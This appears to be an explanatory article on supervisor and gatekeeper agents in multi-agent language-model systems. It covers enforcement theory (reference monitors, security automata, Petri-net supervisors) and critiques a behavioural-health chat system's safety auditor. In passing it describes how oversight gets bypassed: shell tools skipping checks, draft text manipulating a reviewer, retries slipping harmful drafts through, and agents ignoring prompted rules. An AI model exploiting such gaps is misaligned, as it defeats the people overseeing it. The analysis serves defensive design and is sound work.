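# Supervisor and gatekeeper agents in multi-agent language-model systems: whether fixed oversight roles constrain the agents they review

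## What supervisor agents are and how controllers put them in place

A supervisor agent is a language-model agent with a fixed role overseeing other agents in the same system. It may choose which of them works next, combine what they produce, or check their work before a user reads it or a tool acts on it. Developers use supervisor agents in coding assistants, research software, customer service and chat systems for behavioural health. A supervisor that checks work is often called a safety layer, but whether it makes the system safer depends largely on the ordinary software around the model.

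### Agents, pipelines and controllers

A language model takes in text and returns text. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposal for building checks into agent software, defines an agent as a language model run in a control loop, where it receives a goal, calls tools, and continues until it decides it has finished. A tool is any function that the surrounding program lets the model call, such as a web search or a command that cancels a customer's order. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists an agent's parts as a model, tools and instructions. The instructions are the prompt, which is text that the program gives the model. Two agents can therefore be the same model with different prompts and tools, and a supervisor need not be more capable than the agents under it.

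A pipeline is a system in which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The controller is the component that decides which agents run at each turn and in what order. It can be program code, a model working from a prompt, or a mix of both. A content agent writes the text, code or proposed action. A gatekeeper is a supervisor whose approval is required before an output can proceed.

### Routing, merging and reviewing

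The term "supervisor" does not specify an agent's job. In the documentation of LangChain, a company with a widely used open-source framework for building agents, the supervisor is a main agent that decides which subagent to call, what input to give it and how to combine the results. This pattern does not include checking the results for safety unless the developer adds it.

To route a request, the program gives the model the user's message and the name and description of every available agent. The model replies with a call that names one agent, and the program runs it. Systems differ in which agent then replies to the user. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a handoff moves control to the specialist, which replies to the user itself. A routing agent that hands off this way cannot review the reply because it never sees it.

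Merging needs the other arrangement, in which the main agent calls specialists as tools and writes the final answer from what they return. In LangChain's *Multi-agent* overview, this extra pass brings a request to buy coffee to four model calls, compared with three for a handoff. An agent that merges does read other agents' work, but it is prompted to write a good combined answer and reads only what comes back. LangChain warns developers that the supervisor sees only a subagent's final output. In Mastra, another framework, the supervisor model does not see a subagent's tool calls by default, according to the guide *Supervisor agents*.

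A reviewer takes an output and a criterion and returns a verdict. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails* documentation, a function passes the main agent's reply to a second agent prompted to check whether the reply includes any math. The second agent fills in a true-or-false field, and if the field is true, the program throws an error and stops the run. The Safeguard agent in Microsoft's AutoGen framework similarly reviews code that another agent has written.

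Some supervisors serve purposes that have little to do with safety. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one built to catch errors and cut waste. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, it reduced the text that the models processed by an average of 29.68% without changing the success rate on a single attempt. A simple filter that uses no language model calls the supervisor after an explicit error, when an agent repeats itself unproductively, or when a tool returns too much text. A fluent false statement of normal length would meet none of these conditions, so even though the supervisor's role is permanent, the filter might never call it to review the kind of output that a safety reviewer exists to catch.

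### Prompts, code and restricted tools

Suppose a customer-service system has a rule that a reviewer must check every cancellation before the order tool runs. The easiest way to implement the rule is to write it into the controller's prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) gives the example of a router whose prompt includes the line "If the user requests code, route to the Coding Agent", and calls this sort of enforcement "Pretty Please". The paper accepts such text as guidance but objects to relying on it where a hard mechanism is available.

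Models do follow many written rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 6,541 sets of code changes that coding agents made across 268 software projects, and could test 2,053 written instructions against them. Mean compliance was 59.8%, but instructions clustered at the extremes, with agents always following some and never following others. Most of these coding instructions were very different from orders to call a safety reviewer, so the percentage does not apply to such orders. The clustering is more worrying, because it suggests that agents could ignore a prompted review rule every time rather than occasionally. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) also found that agents followed conditional instructions less often than prescriptive or explanatory ones. Rules for calling a reviewer tend to be conditional (for example, if the reply mentions medication, send it to the safety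 agent).

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) offers a closer comparison, with similar author–reviewer loops run under two regimes. Eight runs used CodeScribe, whose program code capped iterations, checked for repeated tool calls and protected certain files. Three runs used Claude Code with the rules stated only in prompts, and one author phase there reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30. Eleven runs is a small sample, and the loops also differed in how they stored memory, but a working iteration cap in code would prevent that overrun regardless.

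With a code-enforced rule, the program calls the reviewer at a fixed point regardless of what any model writes. Many systems use both code-enforced rules and rules written in prompts. The example in CloudWeGo's *Eino ADK* documentation has a supervisor, a research agent and a writer, all running on one model. The supervisor's prompt lists the order of work, with research first and writing second. Code handles the return to the supervisor, using a wrapper around each subagent that adds a transfer event once the subagent finishes normally. The supervisor therefore reliably gets control back after a normal finish. It will probably then pass the plan to the writer, but that depends on the model following the prompt.

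Some rules may be better left in the prompt, because a fixed call costs money even on turns that don't need it, and a program can branch only on conditions it can test. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) acknowledges that a capable model will follow a three-step recipe most of the time. But when a prompt contains twenty-odd rules, they compete for the model's attention, and adding another does not reliably improve compliance. The paper concludes that a system enforces a rule only if it does not rely on the model to follow it.

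Developers can also limit which tools an agent can access. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery system in which a supervisor breaks a request into a short plan and assigns the steps to specialised workers, each with its own prompt and isolated context. The system controls the workers' access to tools through "Hard-Coded Tool Filtering". In Strict Mode, used in production, the program limits each worker's tool list to its role. For example, a worker that searches the literature has no access to the expensive computers that simulate how a molecule fits a protein. Permissive Mode, used for debugging, gives every worker access to every tool. The filter does not depend on a model recognising a problem or issuing a verdict.

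The rest of Mozi relies more on models. A prompt sorts incoming requests, and the supervisor checks each step with a self-correction prompt rather than a separate critic. Checkpoints in the longer workflows pause the run so that a human expert can approve, correct or roll back. The filter does not govern how a worker uses the tools it has. Cao and colleagues report that the computation agent sometimes repeated a failed call and, on open-source models, often invented parameters. The filter would also not stop the literature worker from returning a mistaken finding that leads the supervisor to order a costly simulation from another worker.

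Mozi scored 33 out of 54 on classification tasks, against 20 for Biomni, an earlier system, on the same underlying model. These scores compare two whole systems, and there is no run of Mozi with the filter switched off, so they do not show what the filter contributed. The argument for the filter comes from its design, since an agent cannot call a function that the program does not offer it, unless a permitted tool gives it another way to reach that function.

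### The powers a reviewer can hold

Calling the reviewer is one design decision, and what the controller does with the answer is another. The possible powers, from weakest to strongest, are these:

| Power | What the controller does with the reviewer's answer |
|---|---|
| Comment | Records it; the output goes ahead and the content agent never reads the comment |
| Advise | Passes it to the content agent, which may use it or ignore it |
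| Demand a revision | Sends the output back and requires another version |
| Block | Stops the output |
| Authorise | Holds every output until the reviewer approves it |

Advice can help a lot when the content agent follows it. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a separate critic that could run its own tests but could not edit the work, only return its findings for the coding agent to fix. Across seven models, this raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points depending on the design, compared with 1.2 to 3.3 points from telling the agent at the outset to verify its own work. However, the critic and the coding agent shared a goal. A safety reviewer can't count on that, because it may recommend a reply that looks less helpful under the content agent's instructions.

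The force of a demand for revision depends on what happens when the attempts run out. In Mastra's framework, a developer can attach a scorer that grades the supervisor's output after each round and sends back feedback on whatever fell short. The loop continues until the output passes or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps, so nothing enforces the last demand unless the developer adds a further check.

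Blocking and authorising have different effects when the reviewer gives no answer. In an older guardrails package from OpenAI, a check that fails to run, for example because the configuration names a model that does not exist, counts by default as not triggered, and the run continues. This is usually called fail-open, the term used in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026); a fail-closed system stops when the verdict is missing. Authorisation is fail-closed by design. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the developer can mark an order-cancelling tool as needing approval. The model can still request a cancellation, but the program pauses the run until a person or a policy answers.

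### One turn with each kind of reviewer

Here is a single turn with an advisory reviewer:

```
draft = content_agent(request)
notes = reviewer(request, draft)
reply = content_agent(request, draft, notes)   # may ignore the notes
send(reply)
```

And here is one with a binding reviewer:

```
reasons = none
repeat up to 3 times:
    draft = content_agent(request, reasons)
    verdict, reasons = reviewer(request, draft)
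    if verdict is "approve":
        send(draft)
        stop
send("I can't help with that. A person will follow up.")
```

The program calls the reviewer on every turn in both versions, so a log of activations would show it as fully active in both. In the advisory version, however, the content agent writes the final text after the review, so the user receives text that the reviewer never saw. In the binding version, the program sends a draft only if the reviewer approves it. An error or a timeout does not count as approval, so the program sends nothing in those cases either, provided it catches them.

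Afoud and Wu include this difference in their definition of verification, which requires the controller to enforce the verdict rather than return it as advice that the generating model may ignore. They also require a limit on rejections, after which the system abstains and names the check that failed. In their pilot, on multi-step factual questions with a small model, the versions without verification answered none of ten questions. A version with binding checks answered eight and abstained on the other two. The pilot is tiny, and it tested the checks together with other controls on the loop, so it cannot isolate the effect of binding verdicts.

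The controller makes the reviewer's decisions binding without making them more accurate, so it also enforces the reviewer's mistakes. In the pseudocode, if the reviewer wrongly rejects a good draft three times, the user gets a refusal.

### What it means for a supervisor to constrain

A supervisor constrains the agents under it when it stops a bad output that would otherwise have reached the user or the tool, and a corrected output takes its place. For this to happen, the controller must call the supervisor, which is the only step a fixed role guarantees. The supervisor must also see the relevant part of the work and recognise what is wrong with it. The rest of the system must then follow its verdict, and some component must produce a corrected output.

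A check runs only where the developer has attached it. In OpenAI's agent software, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the last. Tool checks cover functions that the developer defines, but some built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands, bypass them.

Ferrando proves that if two histories look identical to a monitor but call for different answers, no monitor working from that view alone can get both right. In one of his examples, a rule restricts where an agent may send a report. If the software removes the destination before the monitor receives the event, and keeps no adequate label in its place, the monitor cannot apply the rule. A reviewer that reads only a content agent's final message has the same problem with anything the agent did before writing it.

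Whether a reviewer recognizes a fault depends on what it chooses to test. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which a coding agent translated a COBOL program into Python and its own checks passed. The critic tested an arithmetic underflow and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the COBOL original would not. The coding agent then fixed the fault and passed the external grader. A fixed check written in code, by contrast, gives the same result every time but misses any fault its author did not specify.

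Whether a verdict constrains the agent depends partly on when it arrives. OpenAI's input checks run alongside the main agent by default to save time, so the agent may already have used a tool by the time a check fails. This does not meet Ferrando's conditions for real prevention, which require that every effect pass through a point where the program holds the operation, and that a rejection or failure there stop it.

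A critic's finding can be correct and timely and still not change the output. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one critic confirmed that a program failed to finish its clean-up work after a user cancelled a task, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the coding agent finished a repair. Revision can also do damage. Another agent, prompted to recheck its work before finishing, ran deployment tests that wrote test content into the project's live branches. It left the content there and failed a task that the same model passed without the recheck.

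## What the theory of enforcement requires of a supervisor

Computer security had a version of Ferrando's conditions for prevention long before language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that a user might be malicious and able to write programs. Work on that problem produced a standard for access checks, and theorists later worked out which rules a monitor can enforce. Both results are relevant to supervisor agents.

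### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a component called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the request against a list of what that program's user may do. The list might let a user read a file but not change it.

Anderson set three conditions for the checking mechanism. It must run on every request, it must be tamperproof, and it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that cover it completely. The size limit matters because a developer who cannot analyse the mechanism cannot know whether it always runs or decides correctly.

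GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, failed on all three counts. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program read and wrote data by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check switched off. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

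### A prompted reviewer against the three conditions

A reviewer agent prompted to approve or reject each draft reply is certain to run on every reply only if program code calls it. Even then, an agent with a shell tool may be able to act without review.

Tampering is harder to rule out. The program can keep the reviewer's prompt and settings out of the content agent's reach, but the reviewer has to read the content agent's text, which may include a line such as "a clinician has already approved this reply". Gu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* that a prompt's rules and an attacker's text share the same context window, which is the text a model reads at once.

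The reviewer is far too large to meet the size condition. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can check its verdict on every possible draft. Developers instead test it on samples, and sometimes hire people to try to make it fail. Anderson had little faith in this kind of testing because when a team of attackers fails to break in, the owner learns only that the system's security is unknown.

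This standard was meant for military secrets and hostile programmers. Most content agents make mistakes rather than attack their reviewers, so a reviewer that catches most bad drafts is worth having. But its developer is relying on a measured error rate, which may change when the drafts change. The program around the reviewer can meet a higher standard. A developer can check every line of the binding loop in the previous section, which is only a few lines long, and can put the only code that sends replies inside it.

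### Rules that halting can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if its only power is to stop a run that is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has access to the steps so far, but not to future steps or to what the system would have done in other circumstances.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, meaning rules that some bad thing never happens. Write σ for a run and σ[..i] for its first *i* steps. A rule is a safety property if the following holds:

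> For every run σ that breaks the rule, there is some *i* such that every continuation of σ[..i] also breaks it.

In other words, each violation happens at a definite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it.

"Never send a message containing a patient's phone number" is a rule of this type. The monitor can be a security automaton, which is a set of states, each with a list of the steps it allows. The program runs the automaton alongside the agent and halts the agent when it proposes a step that the current state does not allow. This rule needs only one state, which allows every step except sending a message that contains the number. Schneider's example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, needs two states because the automaton has to record whether the agent has read a file.

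"Send" and "containing" are hard to define. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deeply buried, and the definition must include them all. For a coding agent, a web request or an upload to a public repository would count as sending. The agent might also write the number in words or split it across two messages. To detect a split number, the automaton must store earlier text.

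This type of monitor cannot enforce a broader rule against revealing private information. Schneider explains that whether information has leaked depends partly on what the system would have sent if the information had been different, which a single run does not show.

A monitor that can only halt an agent cannot enforce the rule "a distressed user is eventually offered help". If the agent has offered nothing ten turns after the user described a crisis, it has not yet broken the rule, because it could still make the offer on turn eleven. The same is true on every later turn, so the monitor never has grounds to halt the agent, and halting it would guarantee that the offer never comes. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

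Adding a deadline helps only partly. A requirement to help the user "within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent the violation by stopping the agent, since time keeps passing. "Within three steps" is enforceable, because the monitor can halt the agent before it takes a fourth step, but halting it satisfies the rule without helping the user.

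### Suppressing and inserting actions

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors with more powers, which they called edit automata. An edit automaton can suppress an action and let the run continue, or insert an action that the system never proposed. It can also combine the two to delay an action. If a sales agent tries to ship goods before payment, for example, the monitor can hold the shipping order until the payment arrives. Delaying actions in this way lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

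With these powers, a program can enforce the rule about the distressed user. When it detects distress, it records that an offer of help is due. If the agent's next reply includes one, such as the number of a crisis line, the program sends the reply and clears the record. Otherwise, it sends the offer itself before releasing the reply. A timer can make the program send the offer if the agent writes nothing. The user gets the offer whether or not the agent cooperates, as long as the program and the connection keep working.

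Insertion has its own problems. A program cannot hold back a database query if the agent needs the answer before it can continue. A standard crisis message may also be a poor response to what the user wrote. The program must also detect the distress, and a word list, though easy to check, misses indirect language. A model may catch more of it, but again nobody can fully verify the model.

Adding gatekeepers also affects the two example rules differently. Schneider shows that monitors working in series enforce all of their rules together, and that ruling out further runs never breaks a safety property. An extra gatekeeper therefore cannot cause a message containing X to go out, although it may add false blocks. It can, however, block the offer of help that the second rule requires, and a system that blocks every message would obey the first rule while never helping a distressed user.

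### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, built a small language for writing enforceable rules for agents. This rule is for a household robot:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger
    pour
check
    !is_into_wettable_object
enforce
    stop
end
```

The trigger is an event, here the robot's attempt to pour something. The condition is a function in ordinary code that looks up the target in a list of things that can safely get wet (the exclamation mark means "not"). The list includes houseplants but not laptops, so the program stops the robot before it pours water on a laptop.

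A rule can also pause for a user's decision, run a preset action or ask the model to reconsider. Schneider analysed the power to stop, and running a preset action is a form of insertion. Asking the model to reconsider leaves the decision to the agent, so the rule guarantees only that the request is made.

Across ten categories of household hazard, the robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without the rules and none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every traffic violation. The researchers wrote these rules by hand for hazards they already knew about, so the results show that the mechanism works when someone has anticipated the danger.

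Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two categories, totaling 58 programs, the agent's code did not contain the risk. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the paper's headline figure of over 90%. But the code only ensured that a person reviewed each flagged program, and that person decided whether it ran. The researchers took this role and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless.

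The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the household robot, 95.56% of the cases its rules flagged were unsafe, but the rules missed about three in ten unsafe cases. One rule banned all pouring, including watering plants. Others recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples. Code applies these flawed rules as reliably as it applies good ones. Evaluating a rule took under three milliseconds on average, compared with 25.4 seconds for a typical run of the coding agent.

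Rules of this type act at the last moment, which can be too late. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If a rule triggers at ten minutes, the robot may be too far away to get back in time. The paper's monitor learns from past runs how often the robot moves from one situation to another, estimates the chance that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold. Intervening with a new prompt to the agent cut unsafe behaviour in household tasks by 65%, and the agent kept 80% of its usual task completion. A stricter version that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but completed fewer tasks. This approach allows earlier action but is less certain, because the forecasts are estimates.

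### Agent execution as a Petri net

In October 2026 Gu and Zhu published a method that can refuse an action early and still prove that the system stays safe. They model an agent's permitted actions as a Petri net, a diagram in which marks sit in places and actions move them. An action can happen only if the marks it needs are present, and it may use them up. If each human approval adds one mark and each deployment of software spends one, then:

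> unspent approvals = initial approvals + approvals given − deployments ≥ 0

The agent cannot deploy twice on one approval, however it words the request. The model can also tie a mark to a digest, a short code computed from the file the person approved, so the agent cannot use the approval for a different file.

The program executes a proposed action only if it passes four checks: it corresponds to an action in the net, its arguments pass a separate validator, the required marks are present, and the supervisor permits it. The supervisor is a lookup table that the developer computes in advance, with no language model involved. The computation starts from the forbidden states and works backwards. It removes every state from which an event outside the supervisor's control could lead to a forbidden one, along with states from which the task can never finish, and repeats until no such states remain.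 The most permissive safe supervisor refuses only actions that lead out of the remaining states.

For an agent that releases software, the calculation exposed a flaw in the release process. Once a rollout starts, it finishes by itself, and an incident may freeze all releases in the meantime. If finishing the rollout also publishes the software, it could be published during a freeze, so no safe supervisor can let a rollout begin. Adding a separate publishing step that the supervisor can refuse fixes this. Chat systems that show a reply word by word have the same flaw, because the user may have read the reply by the time the reviewer rejects it.

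Gu and Zhu prove that safety in the net carries over to the real system under four assumptions, and describe how a system that breaks any one of them can fail:

| Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| A1. The net's starting state matches the real system | The net starts with an approval that no person gave |
| A2. Each step changes the real system as the net records | The software mistakes a call that deletes the live database for one that deletes a test copy |
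| A3. Every state that the net does not forbid is safe in reality | The developer never listed a leaked password as forbidden |
| A4. Every consequential action passes through the check, and every outside event reaches the net | The agent deploys from a shell, or nobody reports an incident to the net |

The proof goes step by step through a run. The net and the real system match at the start (A1). Every later step is an admitted action, a reported event or internal work by the agent (A4), and each of these keeps them matched (A2). The supervisor never lets the net enter a forbidden state, so the real system is always safe (A3). The result holds for any sequence of proposals, including proposals from an agent that an attacker controls.

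The fourth assumption includes Anderson's requirement that every request pass through the monitor, and extends it to events. Isolating the agent can stop it from acting without the supervisor's knowledge, but cannot ensure that an outside service reports an incident.

Gu and Zhu also ran a simulation in which a script stood in for the agent and sometimes tried to deploy without approval. The net stopped every such attempt, while simulated classifiers that looked for malicious text let some through. The classifiers also missed requests that were innocent but premature, since those contained nothing suspicious. Because the agent was scripted, the simulation cannot show how often a real model would make such requests or whether it would stop trying after a refusal.

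### Why the most permissive supervisor can interrupt more

A supervisor that refuses as little as possible can be more disruptive than one that refuses more when a refused agent tries again, because each attempt requires another call to the model.

In Gu and Zhu's example, an agent can reach its goal directly or by way of a room. The room is safe, but the agent can make a forbidden move once inside. The most permissive supervisor lets the agent enter and refuses only the forbidden move. A stricter one refuses entry, leaving the direct route. Let *a* be the chance that the agent asks to enter on any attempt at the start, and *b* the chance that it asks for the forbidden move on any attempt inside. The expected number of model calls is:

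> most permissive: 1 + a / (1 − b)
>
> stricter: 1 / (1 − a)

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.99, the permissive supervisor needs 51 calls on average and the stricter one needs two. Both are perfectly safe, but with a limit of ten calls, the agent fails its task about 46% of the time under the permissive supervisor and about 0.1% of the time under the stricter one. A health chatbot could have the same problem if it let a content agent start advising on medication and then rejected every draft that named a dose, whereas declining the topic at the start might take only one refusal.

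A stricter supervisor can also need more calls than a permissive one. If *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.01, the stricter supervisor needs 100 calls and the permissive one needs two. Gu and Zhu give a method for choosing what to refuse from an estimate of the agent's habits. A poor estimate leads to extra interruptions but never to an unsafe action, because the method only adds refusals to a supervisor that is already safe. The calculation assumes that the agent does not change its habits after a refusal and cannot see which actions the supervisor would allow. Real agents may learn from a refusal, or repeat the same request until they reach the limit.

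### What the proofs leave to judgement

The same method could apply to a reviewer in a chat system. The reviewer's approval would be a mark tied to the exact text of a draft, and sending a reply would use up that mark. Under the four assumptions, no reply could go out without its own approval, and the content agent could not change the text after review, which it can do when the reviewer is only advisory.

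This proves that every reply the user sees has passed review, but whether it proves that those replies are emotionally safe depends on what "safe" means in the third assumption. The assumption holds if "safe" means "approved by the reviewer". If it means that the reply will not hurt the reader, the assumption fails as soon as the reviewer approves a harmful reply, and the theorem no longer applies. The developer cannot fix this by forbidding harmful replies in the net, because no program can reliably test for harm, though it can test whether a reply contains a crisis number or has been approved. QuadSentinel, a guard system for agents, turns written policies into rules that a program can check, but someone or something still has to judge the facts those rules use.

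Gu and Zhu state a similar limit on their result. It covers which actions happen, in what order and how often, but not cases where a permitted message carries a secret or a person approves a malicious file.

Retries make this boundary more important. A coded check gives the same answer to the same forbidden action every time, so repeating the action doesn't change the result. With a fallible reviewer, each retry is another chance for the content agent to get a bad draft through. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves one harmful draft in ten, and its errors are independent. If the content agent writes up to three harmful drafts in a row, the chance that one of them reaches the user is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, even though the program enforces every verdict.

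## Activation counts and transition tables in a behavioural health system

*A Safety-Aware Role-Orchestrated Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Behavioral Health Communication Simulation* (Cho, 2026) presents a chat system in which one agent checks every reply for emotional safety. The paper also reports how often each agent ran and how often one agent's output followed another's. A developer can get both counts from a log, but neither shows whether the checking agent made any reply safer.

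### Six agents and seven transcripts

The system has four content agents. The Empathizer responds to feelings, the Motivator encourages, the Planner suggests actions, and the Cognitive Restructurer helps a person see a thought differently. The system also has two supervisors. The Director merges the content agents' responses into one reply, and the Responsible Agent audits that reply. Each agent has its own prompt. Cho ran the simulations on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

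The controller also works from a prompt, which contains rules for choosing content agents. For example, it tends to choose the Empathizer when the user is distressed, and may choose the Planner and the Motivator when the user talks about taking action. The two supervisors have a fixed place in every turn.

For the user's side of the conversation, Cho used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews in which people talked to a human-operated virtual interviewer. Cho picked seven participants at random, with a range of scores on a depression questionnaire, and kept only what they said. Cho also removed fillers such as "um" and any utterance with fewer than three tokens (roughly, words). Since the transcripts already existed, nothing the system wrote could affect what a participant said next.

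### One turn in seven steps

1. The program adds the participant's utterance and the recent dialogue to a shared memory.
2. The controller chooses content agents, based on the utterance and earlier agent outputs. It can do this up to twice per utterance.
3. Each chosen agent receives a context filtered for its role, with up to three earlier utterances and some recent agent responses, and writes its own response.
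4. The program stores these responses in the shared memory.
5. The Director merges them into a single reply.
6. The Responsible Agent audits the merged reply for emotional safety and ethical appropriateness.
7. The program returns the audited reply and exports a log of agent activity.

Cho does not explain what happens when a reply fails the audit. The seven steps are consistent with the Responsible Agent doing anything from recording a comment to blocking or rewriting the reply.

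### What Cho measured

The Director and the Responsible Agent ran 1,370 times each. The controller called the content agents less often, and the Cognitive Restructurer least often. The Director was the slowest agent, averaging about 3.5 seconds, although its replies were fairly short.

Cho also counted transitions, meaning how often one agent's output directly followed another's. The Director's output followed the Responsible Agent's 663 times, the Empathizer's 341 times and the Motivator's 196 times.

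To assess quality, Cho had GPT-4-turbo score a sample of 50 responses on a five-point scale. These are the averages for each role:

| Agent | Empathy | Helpfulness | Coherence | Appropriateness | Role alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathizer | 4.80 | 3.80 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Motivator | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.83 | 5.00 |
| Planner | 3.60 | 3.80 | 5.00 | 4.80 | 4.60 |
| Cognitive Restructurer | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
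| Director | 4.00 | 4.11 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Responsible Agent | 3.86 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.93 | 5.00 |

GPT-3.5-turbo then sorted the responses into 12 types of intent. The most common were psychoeducation (giving information about mental health) at 34%, empowerment at 20% and encouragement at 14%. Validation made up 8%, cognitive reframing 6%, and reflection and coping suggestions 4% each.

### What 1,370 activations show

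An agent's activation rate is the share of turns in which the controller calls it. The rate is 100% for the two supervisors, which Cho attributes to the design in the caption to the activation chart. A crash or a skipped call would have lowered the rate, so the count confirms that the software ran as Cho intended. But the Responsible Agent would also have run 1,370 times if it had approved every reply without reading it.

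It isn't clear what the 1,370 turns are. Cho gives the smallest and largest number of utterances per participant, 75 and 221, so the seven participants together produced between 671 and 1,401. The system may have run once on almost every one of 1,370 utterances, or twice on each of 685, or something in between.

### Transitions from the auditor to the Director

The 663 transitions from the Responsible Agent to the Director are harder to explain. The Responsible Agent audits after the Director merges, so within a single pass the Director's output should follow a content agent's, and the Responsible Agent's should follow the Director's. Yet the transition from the Responsible Agent to the Director is the most common one that Cho highlights, and 48% of the Director's outputs come right after the Responsible Agent's.

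Several arrangements could produce this number, and the published counts are not enough to tell which one did. If the system ran twice on each of 685 utterances, and the controller usually chose no content agents the second time, the Director would follow the Responsible Agent about 685 times. Replies that failed the audit might instead go back to the Director for rewriting, in which case the Responsible Agent would be rejecting a remarkable share of them. The log might also link the last output of one turn to the first output of the next. Or the audit may sometimes have run before the merge, so that users received unaudited text.

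Cho treats the transitions as evidence of "structured inter-agent chaining". Chaining means that one agent receives and uses another's output, but a transition count records only which output came next. For this reason, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing how agents reach their results, excludes time order from its list of relations between steps. A log can show that the program put the Empathizer's response into the Director's context. Finding out whether the Director's reply depended on that response usually takes an experiment, because it requires knowing what the Director would have written without it.

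Some of Cho's other observations bear more directly on chaining, although Cho gives no figures for them. With generic instructions, the agents produced fragmented dialogue and hardly built on each other's work. Prompting them to refer to earlier outputs made the dialogue more coherent.

### What the scores and intents show

The scores rate each agent's own responses and do not compare the same reply before and after an audit, so they cannot show whether the Responsible Agent improved anything. GPT-4-turbo also scored the Responsible Agent for empathy and helpfulness, which are suitable measures for an agent that writes replies to users. The Responsible Agent may well have done so, perhaps by rewriting the Director's text. An auditor that only issued verdicts would need to be scored on whether they were right.

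Every role scored a perfect 5.00 for coherence, so that scale could not separate good responses from better ones. Mean role alignment across all roles is 5.00 in Cho's text, but the Planner's score in the table is 4.60. With 50 responses spread over six roles, a few ratings could move any of these averages.

One of the 50 responses must have been labelled "inappropriate". The seven intents with published percentages account for 45 responses, and Cho reports that all 12 types appeared, so the other five types, including "inappropriate", must have one response each. Cho treats the presence of all 12 types as a sign that the system covered the full range of intents, but doesn't report which agent wrote the response labelled "inappropriate", whether the Responsible Agent objected, or whether the user would have seen it. Those details matter in a system with a safety auditor. The label might also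 be a mistake, since every role averaged at least 4.80 for appropriateness.

### The missing comparison and Cho's own claims

The abstract mentions trade-offs against a single-agent baseline, but the paper reports no figures for one. It also reports no count of the replies that the Responsible Agent blocked or changed, and Cho did not add test inputs designed to draw out an unsafe reply. Without these, there is no evidence about whether the audits made the conversations safer.

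Cho presents the system as a tool for simulation and analysis rather than a treatment, and acknowledges that the paper relies on automated scores instead of human judgement and does not measure effects on real users. Cho also notes that the filtering may remove short utterances that matter emotionally. For example, the system would never reply to "No hope" because it falls below the three-token limit.

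Cho's claims about safety go further than the results. Cho concludes that the way agents are sequenced and supervised "meaningfully shapes" the dialogue's safety characteristics, but supporting this would require a comparison between different arrangements. Cho also describes the Responsible Agent as a structural safeguard, which would require evidence that it stops something. Cho's argument that a dedicated agent makes safety behaviour observable is stronger, because a separate audit step gives the developer an obvious place to record verdicts and changes. If the log had kept those records and Cho had published them, readers could have checked whether the Responsible Agent constrained the agents it reviewed.

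### Precision and recall for agents the controller can skip

Activation data are more informative for agents such as the Empathizer, because the controller has to decide when to call them. To judge those decisions, someone must label which agents each utterance needs. Precision is the share of an agent's calls that were needed, and recall is the share of needed calls that took place. Suppose experts decide that 100 utterances need the Empathizer, and the controller calls it 90 times, including on 60 of those utterances. The Empathizer's precision is 67% and its recall is 60%. An agent that runs on every turn automatically has perfect recall.

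Overall routing accuracy can mislead when most requests are of one type. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) tested routers on 351 requests for four agents, 289 of which belonged to the same agent. A router that sent everything to that agent would be right 82% of the time. The paper therefore relies more on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each agent and gives every agent equal weight. Macro-F1 exposed a weakness in the router that tried keyword rules before calling a model. Requests for database queries often began with "Show me", so the rules sent them to the agent that draws charts, even where the model would have chosen correctly. In a mental health chatbot, a router could similarly have high accuracy while missing most of the rare messages that need a crisis response.

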